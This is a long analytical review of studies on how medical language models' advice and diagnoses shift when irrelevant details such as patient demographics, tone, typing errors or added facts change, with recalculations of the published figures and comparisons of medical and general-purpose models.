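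Subedi reports that mentioning homelessness even shifted some of the models' diagnoses towards psychosis caused by drugs or alcohol. Drug and alcohol problems are more common among homeless people, so some rise in the probability of this diagnosis is reasonable, but homelessness alone is weak evidence about any one patient.

Saravi and colleagues cite a much larger audit of emergency cases by Omar and others, which covered more than 1.7 million answers from nine models. They summarise it as finding that the models more often directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards invasive treatment or mental health assessment. This extra care can do harm if it is unnecessary, because invasive procedures carry risks and a psychiatric assessment can delay the search for a physical cause.

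Young and Matthews describe another triage audit, in which Jarrett and others judged the models' priorities against what happened to the patients. Homelessness, substance use, psychiatric history, frequent visits and age led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance status did not. If that pattern holds more widely, a model could pass tests limited to race and sex and still put homeless or older patients at risk.

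### When the recommendation holds but the rest of the reply changes

A model can make the same recommendation to different patients but give them different information. In *Examining Age Bias in ChatGPT Responses to User Questions About Decision-Making*, McDarby, Mroz and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT a question from a hypothetical patient with advanced cancer: "Should I look for other treatments or focus on my quality of life?" The patient was 45, 65 or 85 years old, Black or White, Hispanic or not, and insured or uninsured. Three people checked 96 replies for nine topics, such as hospice care and second opinions.

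The replies suggested talking to the medical team about equally often at every age, and the same was true of mentioning hospice or palliative care. But they mentioned clinical trials more often to the 45-year-old than to the older patients (*p* = 0.01). Some difference could be reasonable, since an 85-year-old is more likely to be too frail for a trial. However, many trials accept fit older patients, and patients who never hear about them may not think to ask.

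The evidence for this difference is modest. Even with no real effect, there is roughly a 10% chance that at least one of the nine topics would show a *p*-value this low. Each of the 24 combinations of patient details also had only four replies on average, too few to show how much the content varies between replies to the same patient.

Similarly, in the dental audit, adding race and sex changed Claude's diagnosis in 14.1% of cases but the treatment plan in the same answers in only 2.0%. This is probably because Claude recommended root canal treatment for nearly every patient, and its two most common diagnoses, deep decay and infection at the tip of the root, can both lead to that treatment. A test that recorded only the treatment would have missed most of the changes in diagnosis. These could still affect the patient, for example if another dentist later relied on the diagnosis.

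Stated confidence was even less stable. GPT-5.4 gave a different number in 45.6% of comparisons, although its average confidence for each racial group was at most about half a point (on a scale from 0 to 100) above its average for White patients. Small changes can matter if a clinic uses the number to decide which answers a dentist must review. GPT-5.4's average confidence was 80.1, so with a cut-off at 80, a change of one or two points would often determine whether a dentist reviewed the answer.

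A model's explanation can also omit the detail that changed its answer. Suppose a model sends the ankle patient to the emergency department when he is 37 but not when he is 34, and repeated runs confirm the difference. If its explanation mentions only the swelling both times, it is incomplete, because the swelling was the same in both versions. Someone who read only one reply could not notice this. Young and Matthews asked for a one-sentence reason with each answer on pain but did not analyse these sentences, so their results cannot show whether the models justified the same treatment differently for Black and White patients.

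## Changes of wording and tone, and added irrelevant facts

Patients with the same sprained ankle may describe it differently. One might write "my ankle is swollen", another "I think my ankle might be a bit swollen", and a third "wow, my ankle is really swollen!" If the swelling is the same, the advice should be too. But tone is harder to edit than age, because words that express doubt or alarm can also carry medical information. For example, a patient who says "I might have fainted" is reporting something different from one who says "I fainted".

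Much of the evidence on tone comes from three linked studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. All three use the same yes-or-no questions: whether the patient can manage the problem at home, whether they should see someone in person, and whether they need a test, scan, referral or other medical resource. In all three, models' answers change with the wording, but the results seem to conflict on whether patients end up with too little care or too much.

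### Nine edits to patients' messages

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) uses patients' messages from two sources. OncQA is a set of invented cancer patients, each with a summary of the medical record and a message to the care team. The other source is a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer health questions. The researchers removed cases that depended on the patient's sex and report using 225 vignettes in total.

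The researchers made nine edited versions of each message. Llama 3 8B wrote four, one each to swap the patient's gender, remove the gender, make the message sound uncertain, and make it "colourful" with exclamations and stronger adverbs. A simple program made the other five, which added exclamation marks, typing errors or extra spaces, or put the text in lower case or capitals. The edits imitate patients who, for example, are anxious about their health, have limited English or have little experience with computers.

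GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B and the medically specialised Palmyra-Med 20B each answered every version of each message three times in free text at temperature 0.7, which gave 6,750 replies per model. Llama 3 8B then labelled each reply yes or no for each of the three questions. To allow for run-to-run variation, the researchers subtracted the rate at which repeated replies to the original message disagreed from the flip rate. The table gives the resulting excess flip rates in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

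| Edit | Manage at home | See someone in person | Test or other resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

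All of these 27 rates were significantly above zero except the one for the effect of extra spaces on tests. Advice about managing at home was the least stable under every edit, including those that changed no words.

The published average excess for that question, 7.3 points, is large. The excess depends on the square of the shift in probability, so 7.3 points corresponds to a typical shift of about 27 percentage points per message, up or down (√0.073 ≈ 0.27). This could be an overestimate, because the researchers subtracted only the disagreement between replies to the original messages, and replies to the edited messages may have been less consistent.

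In this experiment, Llama 3 8B generated the rewrites, was one of the models tested, and coded every reply. That makes its mistakes hard to separate from the effects of the edits. For example, a model might answer an anxious message more soothingly but still tell the patient to call a doctor. If Llama 3 8B codes the soothing tone as advice to stay at home, the study records a flip even though the advice did not change. The researchers checked the coding by hand but list the coding among the study's limitations.

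After most edits, the models' advice on whether to seek in-person care also changed more for women than for men, and women more often lost a recommendation they needed. With extra spaces in the text, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. When the researchers removed all stated gender and asked each model to guess it, they found similar gaps between the patients a model took for women and those it took for men. The guesses may reflect something else in the messages, such as the type of complaint, so this does not prove that the guessed gender caused the gaps.

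A second experiment used 1,333 exam and dermatology cases, presented either as plain vignettes or as conversations in which a program played the patient. Seven of the edits lowered the accuracy of the models' diagnoses by 5 to 9 percentage points. The average drop was almost the same in multi-turn conversations (7.6 points) as in plain vignettes (7.5), although the researchers conclude that conversation makes the problem worse.

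It is also odd that edits as different as swapping the patient's gender and typing the case in capitals lowered accuracy on plain vignettes by similar amounts (7.7 and 8.0 points). Random variation wouldn't lower accuracy on average, so something else that all the edited versions shared, such as an extra processing step, may have contributed. Running the unedited cases through the same steps again would show whether it did.

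### Rewrites that changed more than the tone

To test whether people also react to such edits, Gourabathina and colleagues gave edited cases to 36 medical students in the MedPerturb study. They used 100 patient messages in five versions (the original, two gender edits, and the uncertain and colourful tones) and 100 exam-style cases in three formats. Three students read each of the 800 texts, and no student saw two versions of the same case. Four models, nearly the same set as in *The Medium is the Message*, answered the same questions three times each. The students gave 7,200 answers and the models gave 28,800.

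The researchers conclude that changing gender and tone affects models more than people. They base this on mutual information, which is a weak measure here because the models hardly ever recommended managing at home. Their other results suggest that the colourful rewrites changed the students' answers a lot.

The majority of students agreed with the majority of models about managing at home in 38% of cases on the original cancer messages and 94% on the colourful versions. If the models answered "no" to nearly everything both times, the share of cases where most students answered "yes" must have fallen from about 62% to about 6%. Agreement on the Reddit posts also rose, from 54% to 84%.

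The rewrites of one message show why the students might have changed their minds. In the original, a woman on chemotherapy says she felt lightheaded and almost passed out when she got up, but her husband caught her. She asks what she can do to feel better. In the colourful version, she also says she is "seriously worried" about her health and asks whether she should go to the emergency room. In the uncertain version, she is unsure whether she nearly passed out and suggests low blood pressure as a cause.

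These rewrites change the facts as well as the tone. The rewritten messages are also 45% to 62% longer on average, depending on the source and the tone. A student or a model that answers differently may be responding to the new information, so many of these pairs don't belong in an invariance test.

The format changes have the same problem. In each exam-style case, one program played a doctor and another played the patient, and GPT-4 then summarised what the patient had said. The students recommended managing at home over 30% more often when they read the summary instead of the original, while the models' average recommendations hardly changed, which at first sight makes the models look more reliable.

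But the summaries left out some facts and added others. One original describes a 45-year-old man with a greasy, scaly rash around his nose and eyebrows. The program that played the doctor never asked his age, so neither the conversation nor the summary includes it. The summary also adds that he has no known allergies. When a rewrite leaves out the patient's age, part of any difference in the answers may come from the missing age rather than the new wording. A model that gives the same advice with or without the age could be robust, or it could simply not use the age.

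### Comparison with practising physicians

*Sense and Sensitivity*, by Gourabathina and colleagues, improves on both earlier studies by comparing models with ten practising physicians and by making gentler edits. The researchers told GPT-4o to add at most one or two strengthening or hedging words per sentence and to leave the patient's question unchanged. One edit changed a Reddit user's description of arms that sometimes hurt after a sneeze to "really sometimes hurt", which is clumsy but adds no new symptom.

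The researchers started with 1,954 cases and made up to four edited versions of each, for a total of 6,232 texts. They swapped or removed gender in exam questions, other written cases and patients' messages, but changed the tone only in the messages. The physicians made 7,356 annotations on 2,454 of the texts, three for nearly every text. Five models gave 226,191 responses. Four ran at temperature 0.1, and the fifth, DeepSeek-R1 32B, always chose its most probable token. The researchers used each model's majority answer from three runs, so random sampling should matter much less than in the earlier studies.

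On the unedited cases, three models were about as accurate as the individual physicians, who matched the majority of their panel 90.5% of the time. GPT-4o scored 91.7%, Qwen2.5 32B 89.9% and Llama 3.3 70B 89.7%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.1% and MedGemma 27B 74.2%, both worse than always giving the more common answer to each question, which would have been right about 84% to 85% of the time.

The most important control keeps only the clinician-stable cases, where the physicians' majority answer did not change. The researchers applied it separately to each question and each edit, and compared accuracy on the same cases before and after the edit. The table shows the average change in accuracy over the four edits, in percentage points.

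| | Overall | Manage at home | See someone in person | Test or other resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| MedGemma 27B | −1.3 | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.5 | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −13.0 | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −14.2 | −0.7 | −22.5 | −19.5 |

(The published summary gives −12.5 for DeepSeek-R1 on seeing someone in person, but the detailed results and the overall figure both imply −22.5.)

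The physicians' accuracy changed by 0.8 points, while the models' accuracy fell by between 1.3 and 14.2 points. MedGemma's fell the least, but it was also the lowest to begin with. Qwen2.5's accuracy on the question about seeing someone in person fell by 16.3 points, so at least 16.3% of its answers to that question changed.

The models' losses are good evidence that they react to wording that leaves physicians' broad recommendations unchanged. The physicians' 0.8-point change is weaker evidence that physicians are steady, because the control removes every case in which their majority answer changed, so only individual dissenters can move the average.

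The number of discarded cases gives a better idea of how much physicians vary. The physician panel's majority answer on whether the patient should be seen in person flipped in about 10% of cases after a gender swap. Its majority answer on whether the patient should manage at home flipped in 26.5% of cases after a colourful rewrite. Some of these changes are due to chance, since different physicians read the two versions, and some may be correct reactions to a changed meaning. The study reports no matching flip rates for the models.

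For the colourful tone, physicians and models can be compared on all the cases, including those the control discards. Physicians' accuracy fell by about 5 points on both the Reddit posts and the cancer messages, and GPT-4o's fell by about 10 on both. Llama 3.3 lost 5.3 points on the Reddit posts and 4.4 on the cancer messages, which looks no worse than the physicians' drop.

But the physicians' starting accuracy is slightly too high, because each physician's own vote helped to decide the right answer to the original case. If every physician were independently right 90% of the time, each would match the majority of their own panel of three this often:

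0.73 + 0.27 × 2/3 = 91%

Here 0.73 is the chance that all three agree. Each would match the majority of a separate panel only about 88% of the time:

0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028 ≈ 88%

Physicians would therefore appear to lose about 3 points even if the text were unedited. Their real loss under the colourful tone is probably closer to 2 points, and the models still appear more sensitive than they are.

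On clinician-stable cases, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on whether the patient should be seen in person fell by 21 to 24 points under every edit, whether GPT-4o had removed the patient's gender or added a few hedging words. GPT-4o's accuracy on the same question varied much more with the edit, falling by about 3 points for gender and 8 to 9 for tone. DeepSeek-R1's nearly constant drop suggests that it was reacting to something common to all the edited texts. The study has no control edit, such as asking GPT-4o to copy the case with one neutral word changed, so it can't separate the effect of tone from the effect of any rewrite by GPT-4o.

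The researchers acknowledge that an unchanged yes-or-no answer does not prove clinical equivalence, so they say they test whether models change their recommendations when physicians do not. This is a more modest claim than that every edit was irrelevant.

In one of their examples, a cancer patient reports difficulty and pain when swallowing for a week. The uncertain version says "some difficulty swallowing" and asks whether this is "likely" a side effect of treatment. Physicians recommended a visit and a test or referral for both versions, but four of the five models dropped both recommendations after the edit. The word "some" could suggest a milder problem, so a small change in a model's probabilities would be reasonable. But a patient who may be unable to eat normally still needs to see someone, and the physicians' answers support that.

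All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the sizes of these losses may not apply to the chatbots that people use now.

### More care or less care

In *The Medium is the Message*, the edits seem to push models towards recommending too little care. Models wrongly advised patients to manage at home about 4 percentage points more often after the edits than when they answered the original message repeatedly. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, most models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and the edits often made this worse. A hospital would need to read both studies to see the risks of seriously ill patients staying at home and of crowded waiting rooms.

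Part of the conflict comes from differences in what the studies count. The 2025 results include the rate of flips towards less care, but not the rate of flips towards more. If both published rates are shares of all cases, subtracting the rate of flips towards less care from the rate of all flips gives the missing rate. The table shows the result for the published averages, in percentage points above the variation between repeated replies.

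| Question | All flips | Towards less care | Towards more care (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage at home | 7.3 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| See someone in person | 2.8 | 3.8 | −1.0 |
| Test or other resource | 3.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

The negative number means that flips towards more care were rarer after an edit than between repeated replies to the original. On this calculation, the edits reduced recommendations to see someone in person but increased recommendations for tests. The result for managing at home is less clear. The published averages differ somewhat from the plain averages of the nine edits. The plain averages are 3.8 points towards less care and 3.9 towards more, which leaves almost no net shift.

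The same study also reports that overall accuracy on these messages did not change. If more patients wrongly lost care, another kind of error must have become rarer, or some wrong answers must have become right. Gourabathina and colleagues say that they set out to show that answers change, and do not claim that a given edit reliably shifts them in one direction.

Simple noise could even produce both findings at once. Imagine 100 patients, of whom 84 need to see someone and 16 don't, and a model that is right about 90% of each group. Now suppose an edit replaces a fifth of the model's answers with a coin toss. The error rate in each group becomes

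0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%

Missed care and unnecessary care have both risen from 10% to 18%. Researchers who reported only missed care would conclude that the edit pushes patients towards self-care, while those who looked at unnecessary care would find too many visits. Because most of the patients need a visit, about seven more would miss one they need, while about one more would get one they don't need.

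Differences between the models may also contribute. The two studies share no model, except possibly a version of Llama 70B, and *Sense and Sensitivity* shows that models can fail in opposite ways. When the question was about managing at home, Qwen2.5 recommended unnecessary care less often than several other models, but after some edits it more often failed to recommend needed care.

However, the models can't be the whole explanation. MedPerturb used almost the same models as *The Medium is the Message* and took its messages from the same two sources, yet its models hardly ever recommended managing at home. The main difference is how the researchers asked. MedPerturb required a direct "yes" or "no", whereas the earlier study let the models write a normal reply and used Llama 3 8B to identify the recommendation. Asked directly whether a cancer patient should stay at home, a model may choose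 the cautious answer, but in a free reply to the same patient it may suggest rest and fluids first and mention seeing a doctor only at the end.

Small changes to the prompt can also change the answers. When Gourabathina and colleagues asked all three MedPerturb questions together instead of separately, at temperature 0, between 11% and 21% of the answers changed, depending on the model and the question. Telling the models that they were oncologists instead of physicians changed 2% to 16% of answers. These changes are as large as many of the effects of tone. *Sense and Sensitivity* asked its three questions together and MedPerturb asked them separately, so their results aren't directly comparable.

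The reference answers also differ. *The Medium is the Message* had clinicians' answers for 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts, while *Sense and Sensitivity* used the majority answer of three physicians. This could change which flips count as errors, but it can't explain why the models in *The Medium is the Message* moved towards recommending less care, because those flips can be counted without reference answers.

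The conflict therefore seems to come more from how the researchers asked their questions and counted the answers than from the reference answers. To settle it, a tester could give the same edited messages to the same models in both formats, and report flips towards more care and towards less care separately. Both counts are necessary because the same type of edit can cause either kind of flip. In an example from Gourabathina and colleagues, a patient with stomach pain said that lunch was "possibly spicy" instead of "somewhat spicy", and the message included a few similar hedges. All five models then recommended a test or other resource that they had not recommended before, and that physicians thought unnecessary for both versions of the message. The same type of edit made four models withhold care from the patient who had trouble swallowing.

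### Added facts

Real patients also mention things unrelated to their problem. The man with the sprained ankle might add that he was on his way to a concert, or that his neighbour recently had a heart attack. Adding a fact is a cleaner edit than changing the tone, because every original sentence can stay unchanged. But the tester has to show that the new fact is clinically irrelevant, since some facts that look irrelevant do affect what the right answer is.

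In Subedi's 52-case study, irrelevant remarks changed the diagnosis in three of the ten edited cases for one model and four for the other. *Medical Large Language Models Are Easily Distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) tested the same weakness with MedDistractQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam with distracting sentences added. Some of these sentences used a medical word in a non-medical sense, such as "Cancer" for the star sign. Others mentioned a health condition unrelated to the question. The added sentences lowered accuracy by up to 17.9%.

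A model that reacts to the star sign is plainly wrong, because it has confused two meanings of a word. Testers need to take more care with mentions of someone else's illness. A neighbour's heart attack is irrelevant to the patient's own risk, but a brother's heart attack at 40 is family history, which a doctor assessing chest pain would want to know.

Irrelevant facts are even harder to choose in psychiatry. *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, the test of hospitalisation risk mentioned earlier, added up to 50 supposedly insignificant features to the descriptions of 50 synthetic patients, in about 44,000 runs. One of these features was drinking coffee, which may be relevant for a psychiatric patient even though it wouldn't be for someone with a sprained ankle.

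A psychiatrist might reasonably ask how much coffee a patient drinks. Caffeine can worsen anxiety and disturb sleep, and lost sleep can help trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder. Caffeine also changes the levels of some psychiatric drugs. The same enzyme breaks down caffeine and the antipsychotic clozapine, so a patient who starts drinking a lot of coffee can end up with more clozapine in the blood. Caffeine makes the kidneys remove lithium faster, so a patient on lithium who suddenly gives up coffee may see the level of the drug rise.

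Most adults drink coffee, so knowing only that a patient does adds very little information. It should hardly change a predicted risk unless the description also includes a large intake, a recent change in intake, or a drug that interacts with caffeine. A model that raises its predicted risk of hospitalisation from 10% to 30% because a patient drinks coffee has changed its prediction too much, even if the right change is not exactly zero.

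Adding many features at once creates a further difficulty, because small effects can add up. Suppose each of 50 features makes hospitalisation very slightly more likely, with a likelihood ratio of 1.02, and the features are independent. Together they multiply the odds by

1.02⁵⁰ ≈ 2.7

A patient whose risk was 10% would then have one of about 23%. Each feature alone would raise it by less than 0.2 percentage points, which a reviewer would call insignificant. If about half the features raise the risk and half lower it, the effects mostly cancel, so testers need to check the direction of each effect as well as its size.

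A fact can also seem important just because someone wrote it down. Doctors don't normally record every habit, so if a note mentions coffee, the writer may have thought it mattered. A model that has learned from such notes could treat the mention as a warning sign. That inference would be sensible for a real note, but it would mislead the model when a tester has added the fact at random.

A tester could separate these explanations by comparing the effect of mentioning coffee with the effect of mentioning facts that no psychiatrist would use, such as the colour of the patient's front door, in sentences of the same length. The tester would also need to run the unedited description repeatedly, because scores vary between runs and the average absolute difference is therefore above zero even when an added fact has no effect. If mentioning the front door changes the risk score as much as mentioning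 coffee does, the model is probably reacting to extra text. If only the mention of coffee changes it, psychiatrists would have to judge whether a change of that size is justified for that patient.

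## General-purpose and medically specialised models compared

Medical training could make a model's answers more consistent when irrelevant details change. A model trained on more text about ankle injuries might be less likely to change its advice about a mild sprain because the patient is 37 rather than 34. But the extra training could also damage the model's existing abilities. To find out which happens, a tester needs to compare a specialised model with the general-purpose model its developers started from, so that the two differ only in medical training.

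The general-purpose and medical models should have the same number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) and get the same vignettes, prompts and settings. The tester should run each model repeatedly on the same input, because one model's answers may vary more by chance. Suppose an edit flips 20% of the medical model's answers and 15% of the general model's, while repeated runs on the same input disagree 12% of the time for the medical model and 5% for the general one. The excess flip rates are then 8 and 10 percentage points, so the medical model is less reliable overall, but the edit affects its answers slightly less.

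Testers also need a rule for replies that contain no answer. If they count two such replies as a match, a model that never answers will look perfectly stable.

A hospital choosing between a small medical model and a large general chatbot can compare the two directly to see which one's answers change less when clinically irrelevant details change. But that comparison can't show whether medical training explains the difference, because the models also differ in size.

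### Six models and six demographic prefixes

Purkayastha and colleagues compared two medical models, MedGemma 27B and OpenBioLLM 8B, with four general-purpose models in an unmatched comparison. They added a sentence giving age, sex and ethnic group to the start of 150 MedQA questions. Six versions of the sentence covered every combination of two sexes and three ethnic groups (White, Black and Hispanic). Across the six models, 1,097 of the 5,400 answers to these altered questions (20.3%) differed from the same model's answer to the original question.

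The last column of the table comes from a separate test of whether a model can change a case so that a different answer becomes correct.

| Model | Accuracy | Answer changed | Valid change to the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1% | 16.0% | 63.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 31.3% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 81.6% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 30.7% | 24.7% |
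| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 48.7% | 10.7% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0% | 59.3% | 18.0% |

MedGemma is the steadiest model and OpenBioLLM the least steady, although both are medical models. Accuracy predicts this ranking much better than medical training does. MedGemma has more than three times as many parameters as OpenBioLLM, and the researchers did not test the general Gemma and Llama models that the two were built from.

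The change rates in the table average 36.0%, not 20.3%, although every model had the same number of comparisons. Each rate is probably the share of questions on which at least one prefix changed the answer, because each matches a whole number of questions out of 150 (24 for MedGemma and 89 for OpenBioLLM). If so, the 16.0% given earlier as MedGemma's share of changed comparisons is actually a share of questions. Its rate per comparison would be at least 7.6%, since the researchers classified the direction of 68 changes among its 900 comparisons.

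The researchers also report that a single prefix changed more than 80% of OpenBioLLM's answers, which is impossible if all six prefixes together affected only 59.3% of its questions. The exact rates are therefore uncertain.

### Could the changes be due to chance?

The models ran at temperature 0.7, so some answers would have changed even without a prefix. The researchers kept ten runs per question, enough to estimate this variation, but did not report how often the runs disagreed.

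Accuracy does not supply the missing number. A model that is right 87.1% of the time could make the same mistakes on every run, in which case its runs never disagree. At the other extreme, it could be right 87.1% of the time on every question and spread its errors evenly over the four wrong options. Two runs would then disagree this often:

1 − 0.871² − 4 × (0.129/4)² ≈ 24%

Even a little random variation could produce the rates in the table if they count questions with at least one change. Each question has seven answers, one without a prefix and six with. If a model gives its usual answer on 97.5% of runs, the chance that at least one of the seven differs from it is

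1 − 0.975⁷ ≈ 16%

That equals MedGemma's entire rate. OpenBioLLM would reach its own rate by giving its usual answer on 88% of runs (1 − 0.88⁷ ≈ 59%). So the prefixes may have had little effect on either model, and OpenBioLLM may simply vary more from run to run.

All six comparisons for a question also use the same baseline, a single answer to the question without a prefix. If that answer is unusual, the test can record six changes. Of MedGemma's 68 classified changes, 47 (69.1%) were towards more aggressive care, but a few unusual baseline answers could account for many of those 47.

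The prefixes also sometimes contradicted the patient's age. The software was supposed to keep the age already in the question and use 45 only when it found none. One question describes a 25-year-old woman with painful double vision, and a prefixed version begins "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman". Without a prefix, MedGemma's reasoning relied on the patient being a young adult. Its answer changed in four of the six prefixed versions. The contradictory age might explain some of these changes, but the answer stayed the same in the other two versions, which also gave the age as 45. Without repeated runs of each version, the effects of age, race, sex and chance can't be separated.

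### Testing whether a model knows what would change its answer

A model's answers could stay the same under irrelevant edits because the model hardly reacts to any change. Purkayastha and colleagues' other test, which they call counterfactual validity, gives some evidence on whether this happens. For each question, they chose as the target the first option that differed from the model's original answer. The model had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make the target correct, rewrite the question, and answer it again. An attempt counted as valid if the new answer was the target and the change was plausible and small.

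In the heparin question described earlier, MedGemma doubled the patient's weight, which correctly doubled the dose. GPT-4o mini failed on a question about a 24-year-old man with a bowel disease that typically produces granulomas, small clusters of immune cells. It had to change the case so that a different biopsy finding would be correct, but it only changed the man to a woman, and its answer stayed the same.

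Only 228 (25.3%) of the 900 attempts were valid, and 95 of those came from MedGemma. In 385 of the 672 failures, the answer did not move in the required direction. Another 175 changed too much of the case, 104 merely asserted the target answer, and 8 were unreadable.

MedGemma gives steady answers, but its result suggests that they can change. By contrast, OpenBioLLM's answers changed on 89 questions when the prefix should usually have made no difference, yet they reached the target on only 27 when that was the aim.

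The test has weaknesses. The same model writes the new case and answers it, so it may choose the target based on what the case was supposed to show rather than on its details. Some targets may also be impossible to reach with a small change. A model can fail because it is bad at rewriting questions, even if it can identify which facts matter.

No clinician checked the results. GPT-4o mini, one of the six models under test, rated the plausibility of 837 attempts, and MedGemma rated the other 63. GPT-4o mini also screened the explanations for stereotypes. It flagged 58% of the 5,400 prefixed ones, including about 85% of GLM's, and put 1,932 of its 3,128 flags in the category "Other". The high flag rates suggest that it flagged too many explanations. In the double-vision case, for example, it flagged MedGemma's explanation because it might imply that White men are more prone to tumours. These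 ratings and flags don't affect the answer-change rates, because software read the chosen options directly.

### Two pairs of models on intensive-care notes

Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues tested a much more closely matched pair, Phi4-14B and its medical version, Meditron3-Phi4-14B. They also tested OpenBioLLM-70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are the same size but less closely matched because OpenBioLLM is based on the earlier Llama 3. The table shows how often each model's prediction flipped when the researchers changed a vital sign such as heart rate or blood pressure.

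| Prediction and type of note | Phi4 14B | Meditron3 14B | Llama 3.3 70B | OpenBioLLM 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, full note | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.0% | 4.0% |
| Death, template | 32.4% | 26.6% | 29.5% | 10.4% |
| Length of stay, full note | 1.6% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Length of stay, template | 36.9% | 38.1% | 32.9% | 19.0% |

Meditron3 changed its predictions less often than Phi4 when predicting death and slightly more often when predicting length of stay. Both models changed their predictions far more often on templates, which gave them little else to base a prediction on. The type of note therefore affected how often predictions changed much more than medical training did.

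OpenBioLLM flipped less often than Llama in all four rows. A low flip rate is good when the edits are irrelevant, but vital signs matter to both predictions, so here it may mean that a model ignores something important. To check this, the researchers recorded whether the predicted risk or length of stay moved in the expected direction. On full notes, OpenBioLLM's predicted risk of death moved in the expected direction in only 54.8% of cases, compared with 69.5% for Llama, and OpenBioLLM also did worse on the other three combinations. Some of its apparent stability therefore probably comes from failing to use the vital signs properly.

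Meditron3 did not have this problem on templates. Its predictions moved in the expected direction 91% of the time across both tasks, about as often as Phi4's (90%), but its probabilities shifted much less. The average divergence was 0.22 for death and 0.13 for length of stay, compared with 1.37 and 0.62 for Phi4. The two models still had similar flip rates, probably because Meditron3's leading options were closer together, so a smaller shift could reorder them. To judge which model reacted by the right amount, a tester would need to know how much each vital sign should change the risk.

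Changing a patient's race or sex comes closer to testing invariance. Phi4 was one of the two models whose predicted lengths of stay shifted most after these edits, and Meditron3 was not, which is weak evidence in favour of medical training. But the steadiest models under these edits, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B and Qwen2.5 72B, are not medically specialised.

### Matched pairs and reworded questions

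The best evidence on irrelevant edits comes from Alkaeed and colleagues, who checked in several ways that their reworded questions kept the original meaning. Only one of their 14 matched comparisons showed a significant difference in flip rate, and in that one the medical model was less stable. Those comparisons used compressed models, but the researchers also ran four pairs at full precision, with the following flip rates.

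| General model and medical model | DiagnosisQA, general | DiagnosisQA, medical | MedQA, general | MedQA, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 8B Biomedical | 9% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B and MedQwen2.5 7B | 10% | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and MedLLaMA3 8B | 3% | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B and BioMistral 7B | 13% | 13% | 11% | 12% |

In eight comparisons, the medical model changed its answer less often than the general one in three, more often in four, and equally often in one. On average, the medical models changed their answers on 10.5% of rewordings and the general models on 9.5%. MedQwen2.5 changed its answers less often than its general counterpart on one question set and more often on the other.

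The study could have missed moderate differences. For the compressed Qwen3 pair on DiagnosisQA, the published results imply that the difference in flip rate varied from question to question with a standard deviation of about 0.26. With 100 questions, the smallest average difference that the test had an 80% chance of detecting was about

2.80 × 0.26/√100 ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points. A true difference of 3 or 4 points would usually have gone undetected.

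The results also show why the two models should be compared at the same numerical precision. At full precision, MedLLaMA3 flipped 7 points more often than Llama 3.1 on DiagnosisQA. Compressing both models reduced the gap to 2 points, while compressing only Llama would have reduced it to 3. MedLLaMA3 may also not be an exact match for Llama 3.1, since its name suggests that it started from Llama 3.

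Better medical knowledge did not reliably make answers more consistent. Medical training raised the compressed Qwen3 model's accuracy on the original MedQA questions from 56% to 72%, but it also raised the share of questions that the model got right in some wordings and wrong in others, from 32% to 37%. On DiagnosisQA, medical training lowered that share from 28% to 18%.

A newer comparison also found no clear advantage for medical models. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) tested four medical models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and five general ones with 7 to 14 billion. Two general models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B, had the lowest flip rates, but they were also the largest models tested, so their size could be the reason. Some edits removed facts from the case, and with one such edit, every model flipped on at least a third of the cases. Many of those flips may have been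 correct, because the missing fact could have been decisive.

### Rewording compared with a change of computer

Specialised models can be very unstable even when they always pick the most probable token. In *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models*, D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues (2026) tested six small medical models with this setting on 91 questions in paediatric endocrinology (hormone disorders in children). They slightly changed the wording of the prompt, or removed the letters A to E from the answer options.

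They also gave the four best models the original prompt on a second computer with a different graphics processor and different software versions. This is a control, because changing the computer adds no medical information. The table shows how often the answers differed from those to the original prompt on the first computer.

| Model | New wording | Letters removed | Different computer |
|---|---|---|---|
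| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 36% | 52% | 40% |
| Diabetica-o1 | 48% | 52% | 37% |
| Diabetica-7B | 30% | 49% | 25% |
| Meditron3-8B | no output | 65% | 55% |

Rewording the questions changed HuatuoGPT's answers slightly less often than switching computers did. For the two Diabetica models, rewording changed answers 5 and 11 percentage points more often than switching computers. With only 91 questions, each rate has a margin of error of about 10 points. Much of the apparent sensitivity to wording could therefore be sensitivity to any small disturbance, even a rounding difference. Removing the letters had a larger effect, changing answers 10 to 24 points more often than switching computers did.

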